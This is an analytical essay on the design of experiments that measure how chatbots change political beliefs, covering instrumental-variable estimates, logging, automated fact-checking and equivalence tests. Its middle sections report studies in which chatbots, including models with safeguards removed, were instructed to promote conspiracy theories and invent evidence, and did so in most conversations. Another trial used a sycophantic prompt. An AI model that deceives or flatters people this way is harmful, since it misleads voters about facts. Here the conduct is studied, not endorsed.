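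Fresh and Shin apply the same reasoning to features of a conversation and set out the four conditions it requires. The encouragement must be random, increase use of the chatbot, affect belief only through that use, and not discourage anyone from using the chatbot. Random assignment guarantees only the first condition.

The estimate is very imprecise when the encouragement raises use only slightly. If the 1.2 points have a standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the effect of use runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. If the encouragement had raised use only from 10% to 12%, the researcher would divide by 0.02, and a chance error of 0.5 points would become an error of 25 points.

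Encouragement can easily influence belief by itself. A reminder to "Check the rumours about postal voting" suggests that some are false. If reading it lowers average belief by 0.3 points, the chatbot accounts for only 0.9 of the 1.2 points, and its true effect is 3 points instead of 4. The researcher can reduce this risk by sending the control group the same reminder without mentioning a chatbot, although some of these voters may then open one.

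Some voters may also react against the encouragement. Suppose it leads 35% to start using the chatbot and 5% to avoid it, so the difference in use is still 30 percentage points. If the chatbot lowers belief by 4 points in the larger group and would have lowered it by 10 in the smaller one, assignment lowers average belief by 0.35 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.9 points. Dividing by 0.30 gives 3 points, which is smaller than the effect in either group.

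The researcher also has to measure use correctly in both groups. If control voters ask their own chatbots and don't report it, so that 20% of them use one rather than the reported 10%, the correct estimate is 1.2 ÷ 0.20 = 6 points. If encouraged voters tell relatives in the control group about the signature check, the 1.2-point figure is itself too low.

Estimating the effect of hearing the claim, rather than of using the chatbot, requires an even stronger assumption. Suppose the claim comes up for only half of those induced to use the chatbot, or 15% of all voters. Dividing 1.2 by 0.15 gives an effect of 8 points, but this estimate is correct only if conversations in which the claim never came up had no effect on belief in it. That assumption may be false, because a voter who learns how Utah tests its counting machines could reasonably become less worried about postal ballots too.

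The assumption is more plausible in the trial by Velez and colleagues, because the assistants differed only in their instructions about basic income. Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.057 standard deviations among people who saw basic income mentioned. That is far below the 0.36 for a single open conversation, so low exposure explains only a small part of the gap.

Participants' memories are a poor measure of what they heard. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in the United States and Britain that compared outreach by AI with outreach by people. As a robustness check, the researchers used random assignment to estimate effects among participants who correctly identified their condition. More than 95% did so in the AI condition, but only 61% to 65% did in the human one. The researchers asked at the end of a long survey, so many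 of the others may have forgotten. A message can change the views of somebody who later forgets who sent it, and this method would then wrongly attribute the whole effect to those who remembered.

### What to record

Researchers can't work out afterwards what a conversation contained unless they saved it. At a minimum, they need these records for every participant:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
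| Assigned group, and whether the person opened the chatbot | Separates the effect of the offer from the effect of use |
| Full transcript with times, exactly as the participant saw it | Shows what people heard and when they left |
| Exact model version and settings | The same product name can cover several models |
| Full system prompt, including every change to it | The prompt is a large part of the treatment |
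| Whether the chatbot could search the web, what it searched for and what it found | Its answers may change as the news does |
| Whether each item in the battery came up, and whether the chatbot was right about it | Shows which changes in belief the conversation could have caused directly |
| Technical failures | Some people in the treatment group may have received no treatment |

What participants saw can differ from what the model wrote. Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each mention of basic income sounded natural, and their software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced before participants read them. A log of the model's original output would have overstated how much persuasion participants received.

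Researchers need version records because they can measure a policy's effect only if the policy stays the same. A company might update its model halfway through a trial, or add a new source of election information, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Early and late participants would then have received different treatments. A chatbot that remembers earlier users' conversations could also treat later users differently. Costello and colleagues published their prompts and dated model versions, and reported that two sentences in the prompt for the version without facts changed between the two waves of recruitment. They could therefore compare the messages produced with each wording, which were broadly similar. Their records also show that 8 of the 26 people who dropped out of the second experiment after starting the chat had received no message, because the first request to the model had failed.

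Researchers can have people or a language model check the transcripts for each item without seeing the participants' belief ratings. The results can't support a fair comparison between participants, but they help interpret the average effect. If the chatbot had no average effect on belief in the Utah claim and mentioned the signature check in only 15% of conversations, most voters never got the information. With the same null effect and the check mentioned in 95% of conversations, most voters got the information and weren't persuaded.

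## Chatbots instructed to argue for or against a claim

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomised whether a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 Americans. In Costello's earlier trials, chatbots only argued against conspiracy theories, so those trials couldn't show whether a chatbot can also persuade people to believe them.

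### The same kinds of theory, argued both ways

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and, as in *Just the Facts*, rated a one-sentence summary of it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75 continued. Half talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory, and half with one instructed to argue against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

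The table shows the first three studies. In the first two, the researchers also let the model invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The last two columns give the share of the model's checkable claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

| Model | Participants | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
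|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Study 1, the chatbot raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The ordinary model, which had OpenAI's safeguards, had similar effects. When instructed to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards, so the safeguards evidently did little to prevent this use.

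The instruction to be accurate made a large difference, but only to the chatbot that argued for the theory. In 14.8% of its conversations, it didn't try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those. For the average to come out at +4.55, belief in the other conversations must have risen by about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

Slightly more than half of the reduction from the 11.9 points in Study 2 therefore came from weaker persuasion, and the rest came from the chatbot not following its instructions. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation.

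People weren't randomly assigned to Study 2 or Study 3, and the participants in Study 3 were 11 years younger on average, so differences between the samples may explain some of the drop. Within Study 3, people were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other, so such differences can't explain why arguing against the theory worked more than twice as well as arguing for it.

Belief still rose a little, partly because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. Even in the quarter of promoting conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell a Utah voter that officials may count a ballot without an identification number, but not mention that they check the signature. The voter may well conclude that nobody checks who sent the ballot.

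### Four newer models

Study 4 randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, which had their usual safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results for each model when it was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
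| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined in another 15.6%. As a result, people assigned to a chatbot that was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory believed it less afterward. The other three models also lowered belief when told to, by 17.1 to 25.3 points.

Claude had the largest estimated effect, even though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Gemini or Grok. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that lying doesn't make a model more persuasive. The results also come from particular versions of the models. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the study was running, and newer models have come out since.

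### Who moved, and how far

In Study 1, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against the theory and rose by that much for 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of belief.

The limits of the scale could explain some of this difference. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise that far than to fall that far.

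Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political identification made no reliable difference. The gap between the two groups also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

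The results on how people rated the chatbots conflict. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But when the researchers pooled all four studies, they reported higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. Either the ratings reversed sharply in Studies 3 and 4 or the researchers reported the comparison in the wrong direction, and they don't say which, so the paper's main finding that people prefer the misleading chatbot is doubtful.

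### What people said they would share

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Participants did not publish the posts. Five language models rated whether each post supported or opposed the theory. One of the researchers coded 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models about a post's direction 87% of the time.

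Among people who heard arguments against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Among those who heard arguments for the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that proportion fell by 20.8 points.

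Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. They also see the result as evidence against demand effects, since participants who merely wanted to go along with the chatbot should have said they would share more too. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who politely agrees with a chatbot may still be embarrassed to tell researchers that they would post a conspiracy theory.

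### Correcting what the chatbot said

After the second rating, everyone whose chatbot was instructed to promote a theory read that the chatbot might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated the theory a third time.

One participant in Study 2 gave an initial belief rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction, which explained that aircraft trails are condensation.

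Few people moved that far, but average belief followed the same pattern. In Study 1, it fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. Belief did end below its starting point, but people in Study 2 who heard only arguments against a theory ended 12.9 points below theirs. People who were misled and then corrected therefore believed their theory about 10 points more than people who were never misled. Some of the deception's effect may have persisted after the correction. Or the correction may have been less persuasive because it was meant to rebut particular claims, not to argue against the theory as a whole.

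The third rating is also unusually open to demand effects, because the researchers had just told participants that the chatbot had probably misled them. A participant who still found the theory plausible might not have wanted to admit it.

### Which criticisms of the design matter

The trial supports two comparisons, and most criticisms affect only one of them. The first is the total gap between the two groups in Study 1, 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points, which is the effect of hearing one side instead of the other. The second compares 13.6 with 12.1 to test whether a chatbot promotes false theories as effectively as it debunks them.

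None of the four studies included a group that talked about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues left it out because such groups had hardly changed their beliefs in earlier trials. The 25.7-point gap doesn't need one, since chance decided who was in which group. But the split into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed exactly where it was:

| Change without any persuasion | Effect of arguing for | Effect of arguing against | Difference |
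|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Down 1.4 points | 15.0 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Up 2.5 points | 11.1 | 14.6 | −3.5 |

The 1.4 points in the second row is the fall in belief in the control group of *Just the Facts*. Those participants had started out believing their theory, so regression to the mean may have been stronger there. But even a small drift could change the comparison in Study 1, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to +4.0. A downward drift of half a point would make the chatbot significantly better at promoting theories than at debunking them, and an upward drift of just over two points would make it significantly better at debunking them. The finding that the two effects are about equal is therefore much less secure than the finding that both are large.

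Asking the same question again straight after the conversation causes the reverse problem. If people move two points towards the chatbot's side out of politeness, whichever side that is, the true gap is 21.7 points rather than the measured 25.7, but the difference between the two effects is still 1.5 points.

Each participant discussed only one theory, but participants named different ones, so the results don't depend on a single claim as they would in the Utah trial. The lack of true claims is a more serious problem. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so the truthful side was nearly always the one arguing against the theory. If people find it easier to drop a claim than to adopt one, the truthful side would seem more persuasive just because it was arguing against a claim. To separate the effect of being truthful from the effect of arguing against a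 claim, researchers would need to have chatbots argue for and against true claims too. This would also show whether a debunking chatbot improves discernment or just makes people trust official accounts.

Selecting undecided people doesn't bias either comparison, because the researchers randomised them afterwards. They chose this group because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. But undecided people have no firm view to give up, so the effects may be smaller among everyone else. Someone who moves from 55 to 69 has gone from unsure to leaning the wrong way, which isn't yet a misperception.

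### Trials of policies and candidates

The biggest trials of instructed chatbots mostly measure something other than factual belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, covers 19 models and 707 political issues. Across its three experiments, 42,357 adults in Britain took part a total of 76,977 times.

Before and after a conversation, participants said whether they supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. One such policy was reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The average of the three answers measures an attitude, not a factual belief. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats or dogs.

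Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved this average by 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point. The conditions the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved attitudes by 15.9 points. Chatbots in those conversations made 22.5 checkable claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

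Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they believed the claims, so we can't conclude that the most persuasive chatbots left people with seven times as many false beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to ask people afterwards about specific claims from the conversations, and ask the control group about the same claims.

It isn't clear that the inaccurate claims helped persuade anyone. In one test, the researchers told a model to make things up whenever that would be more persuasive, and it did no better than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so this was a weak test of whether making things up helps a model persuade people.

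*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes similar experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on support for candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, although Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts this shift at more than two points. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and people knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

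The prompts told these chatbots to stick to facts, but the chatbots still made some inaccurate claims, and those supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two projects, Vargiu and Nai (2025) see a risk that such chatbots will spread inaccuracies unevenly. The main outcome was support for a candidate, so these inaccuracies don't show that voters who talked to the right-leaning chatbots ended up with more false beliefs.

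Newer trials also don't show how many people came to believe something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed political attitudes more than skilled human persuaders did across 16,088 conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

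A trial can instruct a chatbot to persuade people and still measure their factual beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this with economic misconceptions in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

### How researchers check thousands of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 466,769 claims, too many for people to check by hand. They used one language model to pick out the checkable statements in each message, and another, with web search, to score each statement from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted statements that scored above 50 as accurate.

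Costello and colleagues used a similar procedure with more steps. A model extracted the claims, discarded those too vague to check, and sorted the rest by whether they supported or opposed the theory. A different model with web search then scored them. The team counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40, so the two projects' error rates aren't directly comparable.

To test their procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. The professionals' average accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their claim counts correlated at 0.87. These correlations are high, but they don't show that the error rates are right. If the model scored every claim 10 points too low, the correlation wouldn't change, but more claims would fall below 50. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, and the fact-checking model may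 do worse on messages from models that cite more obscure facts.

Even a good checker can distort an error rate. Suppose it flags 90% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones:

| Claims that are actually false | Claims the checker flags |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% |
| 30% | 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 34% |

The measured share of false claims is almost three times the actual share for the accurate chatbot, but nearly right for the inaccurate one. If researchers know both of the checker's error rates, they can calculate the actual share. For the accurate chatbot, the calculation is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. They can estimate the error rates by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims from every model and condition.

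Errors that depend on a claim's politics are worse because they can create a false gap between the two sides. Suppose 10% of claims are false on each side and the checker catches 90% of them, but it also wrongly flags 15% of true claims that favour right-leaning candidates and 5% of those that favour left-leaning ones. It would report error rates of 22.5% and 13.5%, even though the true rates are equal. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing their checker with professional fact-checkers and with politically balanced groups of ordinary people. According to Waldron, the balanced groups confirmed the pattern.

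These errors do not affect the measured change in belief, which comes from participants' own ratings. They do affect explanations of the change, such as the idea that a chatbot became less persuasive because it had to stop lying. They can also leave participants with false beliefs if the correcting model misses a falsehood or rebuts a true statement. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the corrections.

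### What a chatbot does without such instructions

These trials show what a chatbot can do when told to take a side. This matters because a campaign, a foreign government or the company that runs the chatbot could give it that instruction. The trials don't show how often voters will encounter a chatbot that argues for a false claim, or how long they would listen to it.

The participants were paid, and in the British experiments they talked to the chatbots for nine minutes on average. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, expects that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". That is a fair point about a campaign's chatbot, but it applies less to an assistant that voters already use, whose instructions a company could change without their knowledge.

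In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, chatbots without special instructions refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers to leading questions and affirmed it in about 1%. Suppose, generously, that each of these answers moved people as far as the conversations in Study 1. The average change in belief would be

0.01 × 13.6 − 0.91 × 12.1 ≈ −10.9 points

For a new rumour that chatbots affirm half the time and refute half the time, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 13.6 − 0.5 × 12.1, or a rise of about 0.8 points. Ordinary answers would probably change people's beliefs less, since the chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade them. A voter who only wants to know how Utah checks ballots may also stop reading after the first paragraph.

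## Chatbots used to look up facts, and what to compare them with

A Utah voter who asks a chatbot how officials check postal ballots usually just wants an answer. To test whether the answers leave voters better informed, researchers give people an ordinary chatbot and let them ask what they like. The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does, because many voters without a chatbot would look up the answer elsewhere.

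### What the control group does

| Voters in the control group | What the comparison shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Whether asking a chatbot is better than not looking anything up | The treatment group also spends longer thinking about the topic |
| Chat about cooking | The same, with equal time spent chatting | Almost any relevant information could do better |
| Read a fixed text | Whether a conversation is better than reading | The result depends on how good the text is |
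| Use a search engine | What changes when voters ask a chatbot instead of searching | Results vary between voters and may include AI summaries |
| Read an official guide | Whether a chatbot makes reliable information easier to use | Many voters might never open the guide |

Suppose voters rate the false Utah claim at 40 on average if they look nothing up, 28 if they search the web, and 33 if they ask a chatbot. The chatbot lowers false belief by 7 points compared with looking nothing up and raises it by 5 points compared with searching. Both results are correct, but an official trying to reach people who never look anything up needs the first, while one worried about voters abandoning search engines needs the second.

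*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people researched products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The two groups' decisions were about equally accurate when the AI's information was reliable, but people using the AI tool relied on it too much when its information was wrong.

Some studies have no control group. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 American students rated misconceptions about flu vaccination and climate change before and after using ChatGPT. Answering the same questions twice could account for part of any change, so the comparison can't show how much ChatGPT contributed.

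Jaidka and colleagues compared four groups: a control group, one given links, one given a static text and one given a fact-checking chatbot. If the text and the chatbot supply the same facts, the difference between those two groups shows what the conversation adds. But some participants barely converse. When the chatbot asked one American to describe a photograph, the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic", and the chatbot moved on to its next question.

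Researchers can also keep the chatbot the same and change the text it receives. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala used one model and varied the source of the news articles it received. This separates the effect of the articles from that of the chatbot's style.

The way a fixed text is written can favour one side of the comparison. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, quizzed 193 people about the 1919 Seattle general strike. Those who had read a ChatGPT summary answered more questions correctly than those who had read a blog post by experts. But the researchers had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. That reduced the risk of factual errors, but it also meant that the summary, unlike the blog post, was written for the quiz.

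### Searching can mislead people too

A search engine is the obvious comparison for a chatbot used to look things up, but searching doesn't always leave people better informed. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that people who searched online to check false news could end up believing it more. According to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, people were about 20% more likely to call false or misleading stories true after researchers encouraged them to search (for example, a rise from 30% to 36%). In one experiment, more than a third of the people who looked up such stories came across misinformation.

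A chatbot that does only as well as a search engine could leave voters worse informed about a new rumour than if they had looked nothing up. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the political scientist Kylan Rutherford describes an experiment that compared Google with Perplexity, an AI search tool. When few reliable sources covered a story, both tools seemed to increase belief in misinformation, but Perplexity increased it much less. Whether Perplexity appears to misinform people or help them would therefore depend on whether researchers compared it only with looking nothing up or only with Google.

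Rutherford also says the increase almost disappeared among people who used the AI tool effectively, but the experiment didn't randomise who used it effectively. Many people assigned to Perplexity also checked its answers on Google, so the experiment partly compared Google alone with Google plus Perplexity. People may also combine the tools this way in everyday life, but it makes the effect of Perplexity alone harder to estimate.

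### The British trials

Luettgau and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of chatbots and search engines for looking up political facts. Their trials for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had 2,858 participants in total. They also surveyed British voters in 2024.

The comparison with search involved 1,147 people. Each person researched two topics chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. All of them rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after their research. The paper describes 16 statements, eight true and eight false, but its appendix lists 16 for each topic, or 64 in all.

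The two topics that each person didn't research provide an extra comparison, because people may answer differently the second time just from having seen the statements before. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that beliefs became more accurate after the research, especially on the topics people had researched. The extra improvement on those topics is a better measure of what the research taught people than the total improvement on them.

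Research slightly widened the gap between participants' ratings of true and false statements, by 0.26 on the statistical model's log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of giving a higher rating). As a rough guide, suppose half the participants would otherwise agree with a typical true statement and half with a typical false one. If the 0.26 divides equally between the two, research raises agreement with the true statement to about 53% and lowers agreement with the false one to about 47%.

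The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper, which the researchers revised that November.

### When "no difference" means "equally good"

The paper's title says that conversational AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as" searching the internet. A measured difference close to zero isn't enough to show this, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real difference.

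Researchers use equivalence testing to show that two treatments have practically the same effect. They first decide which differences would be too small to matter. Then they check whether the whole interval around their estimate lies within that zone. Luettgau and colleagues set the zone at −0.05 to 0.05. Under the usual rule, there are three possible conclusions:

| Where the interval lies | Example | Conclusion |
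|---|---|---|
| Entirely inside the zone | −0.02 to 0.04 | Practically equivalent |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.07 to 0.21 | Different |
| Partly inside and partly outside | −0.09 to 0.13 | Undecided |

The last row shows the actual result. Its interval extends beyond the zone on both sides, so the trial establishes neither equivalence nor a meaningful difference.

The interval is wide enough that people might have learned almost a third less from chatbots than from search engines, or about two thirds more. If the average benefit across the two groups is 0.26, a difference of −0.09, the low end of the interval, would mean a benefit of about 0.22 from chatbots and 0.31 from search. A difference of 0.13, the high end, would mean about 0.33 from chatbots and 0.20 from search.

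The trial was too small to settle the question by this standard. The interval extends 0.11 on either side of the estimate, and its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants. Reducing the 0.11 to 0.05 would have taken (0.11 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 4.8 times as many people, or about 5,500. Even then, the interval would fit inside the zone only if the estimate were exactly zero.

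The researchers still have a reasonable case, because their best estimate of the difference between chatbots and search is less than a tenth of the benefit of doing research at all. The main public worry was that chatbots would leave people worse informed, and the data make it unlikely that they are much worse than search. AISI's summary is more careful than the paper's title, describing the gains as "roughly the same". AISI also acknowledges that the trials covered one country, a handful of models and short sessions, and that newer models may behave differently.

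Someone who considered ±0.15 negligible would call the two tools equivalent. That standard is generous, since 0.15 is more than half of the 0.26 benefit. Researchers also shouldn't choose the zone after seeing the result. A government that only wants to know whether chatbots are worse than search could set just a lower limit. This result would pass if the limit, chosen beforehand, were −0.10.

The interval may also be too narrow for conclusions about political claims in general, because the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between statements.

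Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, made a similar comparison in two nationally representative American experiments, one on crime rates and the other on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. ChatGPT users learnt more than people without help and were confident in what they had learnt, but they didn't differ substantively from Google users in either learning or confidence. Again, this doesn't show that the two tools are equivalent.

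Taylor and Richey also report that directly engaging with ChatGPT improved comprehension more than using Google did. But people decide how much to engage, so the results by assigned group are more reliable. Those results suggest that using ChatGPT is clearly better than using neither tool, but not obviously better than using Google.

### Statements with doubtful answers

Some of the British statements have doubtful answers. The researchers counted it as true that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, which is roughly right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. They counted it as false that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, but some scientists have claimed this, whether or not they were right.

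A participant who learnt the correct answer to one of these questions would have received a worse score. Suppose research moves people towards the truth by the same amount on every statement, and a share m of the statements have the wrong answer in the key. Then

measured benefit = (1 − m) × true benefit − m × true benefit = (1 − 2m) × true benefit

If 10% of the answers are wrong, the trial detects only 80% of the benefit and only 80% of any difference between chatbots and search, which makes the two tools look more alike than they are. It would take a very large number of wrong answers to hide a big difference, but the comparison here depends on small differences.

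### Why the persuasive prompts added nothing

Luettgau and colleagues ran separate trials with the other 1,711 participants. Some used ordinary GPT-4o, and others used GPT-4o with either a persuasive or a sycophantic prompt. The persuasive prompt instructed the model to argue for one side of the topic, chosen at random, using only accurate information. The sycophantic prompt gave it ten items about the user's existing beliefs and instructed it to say what the user wanted to hear. Neither prompt detectably changed how well people separated true from false, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

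This does not necessarily conflict with the trials in which chatbots instructed to argue for or against conspiracy theories moved belief by about 12 points or more. The British trials used a measure that could hardly detect persuasion of this kind.

The persuasive chatbot argued for political positions, such as reducing immigration, and both sides of that debate can use true and false claims. The table applies an invented 12-point effect to shortened versions of four of the trial's statements. In the table, each chatbot increases belief in statements that suit its side and reduces belief in the others.

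| Statement | Status in the trial | Chatbot against immigration | Chatbot for immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 750,000 migrants arrived in 2023 | True | +12 | −12 |
| European migrants have paid more in taxes than they received in benefits | True | −12 | +12 |
| Most migrants struggle to speak English | False | +12 | −12 |
| Migration has no discernible effect on house prices | False | −12 | +12 |
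| Effect on average true rating minus average false rating | | 0 | 0 |

Both chatbots change every belief by 12 points, yet the score stays the same. A real list wouldn't balance so exactly, but the researchers chose the side at random, so any remaining effects would tend to cancel out between participants. In the conspiracy trials, by contrast, the researchers measured belief in the same claim the chatbot argued about, in the direction it argued.

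The sycophantic prompt has a similar problem. A chatbot that flatters people may strengthen their belief in any claim that suits their opinions, true or false. It could still have taught them less by leaving out unwelcome facts, but the trial found no sign of this.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. The British researchers compared GPT-4o prompted to persuade with ordinary GPT-4o, which also gives people information. If the ordinary version lowers belief in a false claim by 10 points and the persuasive one by 12, the prompt adds only 2 points. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot told only to inform reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade. A persuasive prompt may therefore add little to a chatbot that already explains the facts well, even though both versions have a large effect compared with an unrelated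 chat.

Another reason is that many statements on the list probably never came up. One statement was that 16% of prisoners don't know when they will be released. Someone could research criminal justice for ten minutes without reading about that. If a conversation lowers belief in one false statement by 12 points and doesn't affect the other seven on the topic, the average fall is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 points. Averaging this way would also reduce the measured benefit of ordinary research, which may help explain why it was so small.

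The seven-point scale is a less convincing explanation. It can register an average change of 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though each step equals 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 points, because many people's beliefs are close to the boundary between two answers. If beliefs are spread evenly between the boundaries, a 12-point change moves about 72% of people's answers by one step and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is then 0.72 × 16.7, or about 12 points, although the coarse scale makes the estimate noisier.

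The participants' initial uncertainty probably isn't the main reason either. The researchers who tested chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories chose undecided people. But in *Just the Facts*, participants already leaned towards believing their theory, and the conversation still lowered belief far more than an unrelated chat did. Few Britons are likely to have had firm beliefs about prisoners' release dates anyway.

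Researchers could test whether the persuasive chatbot changed people's beliefs by scoring each statement on whether it helped the side the chatbot argued for, then comparing people who heard one side with people who heard the other. If ratings moved towards the chatbot's side for both true and false statements, the chatbot was persuasive even though the true-false score didn't change.

### An official guide as the control

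In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot with the official guide that California sends to voters. In October 2024, they recruited 1,463 Californians and randomly assigned each to one of three ballot propositions, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half used the guide as a web page. The others used BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that looked up passages in the guide and based its answers on them. Both groups had the same source, so the experiment tests whether a chatbot makes good information easier to use, but it can't show what happens when a chatbot has bad information.

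Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the chatbot or guide open beside them and earned $0.20 for each correct answer. Two questions covered basic facts from the beginning of the guide, and three required information from later pages.

| | Guide | Effect of BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | +13.7 points |
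| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | +5.5 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | −6.9 seconds |

BallotBot cut the error rate on in-depth questions from 24.3% to 10.6%. It was slightly slower than the guide for basic facts, perhaps because the guide gives those on its first page or two.

The questions may have given BallotBot an advantage. The researchers worded the answers to be hard to find with a text search, which makes a long document harder to use. Chatbot users could paste in the question, and did in about 35% of their messages. The results therefore mainly show how well people found answers, not how much they learned. An open-book test is still a fair way to measure whether a voter could get the right answer while filling in a ballot at home.

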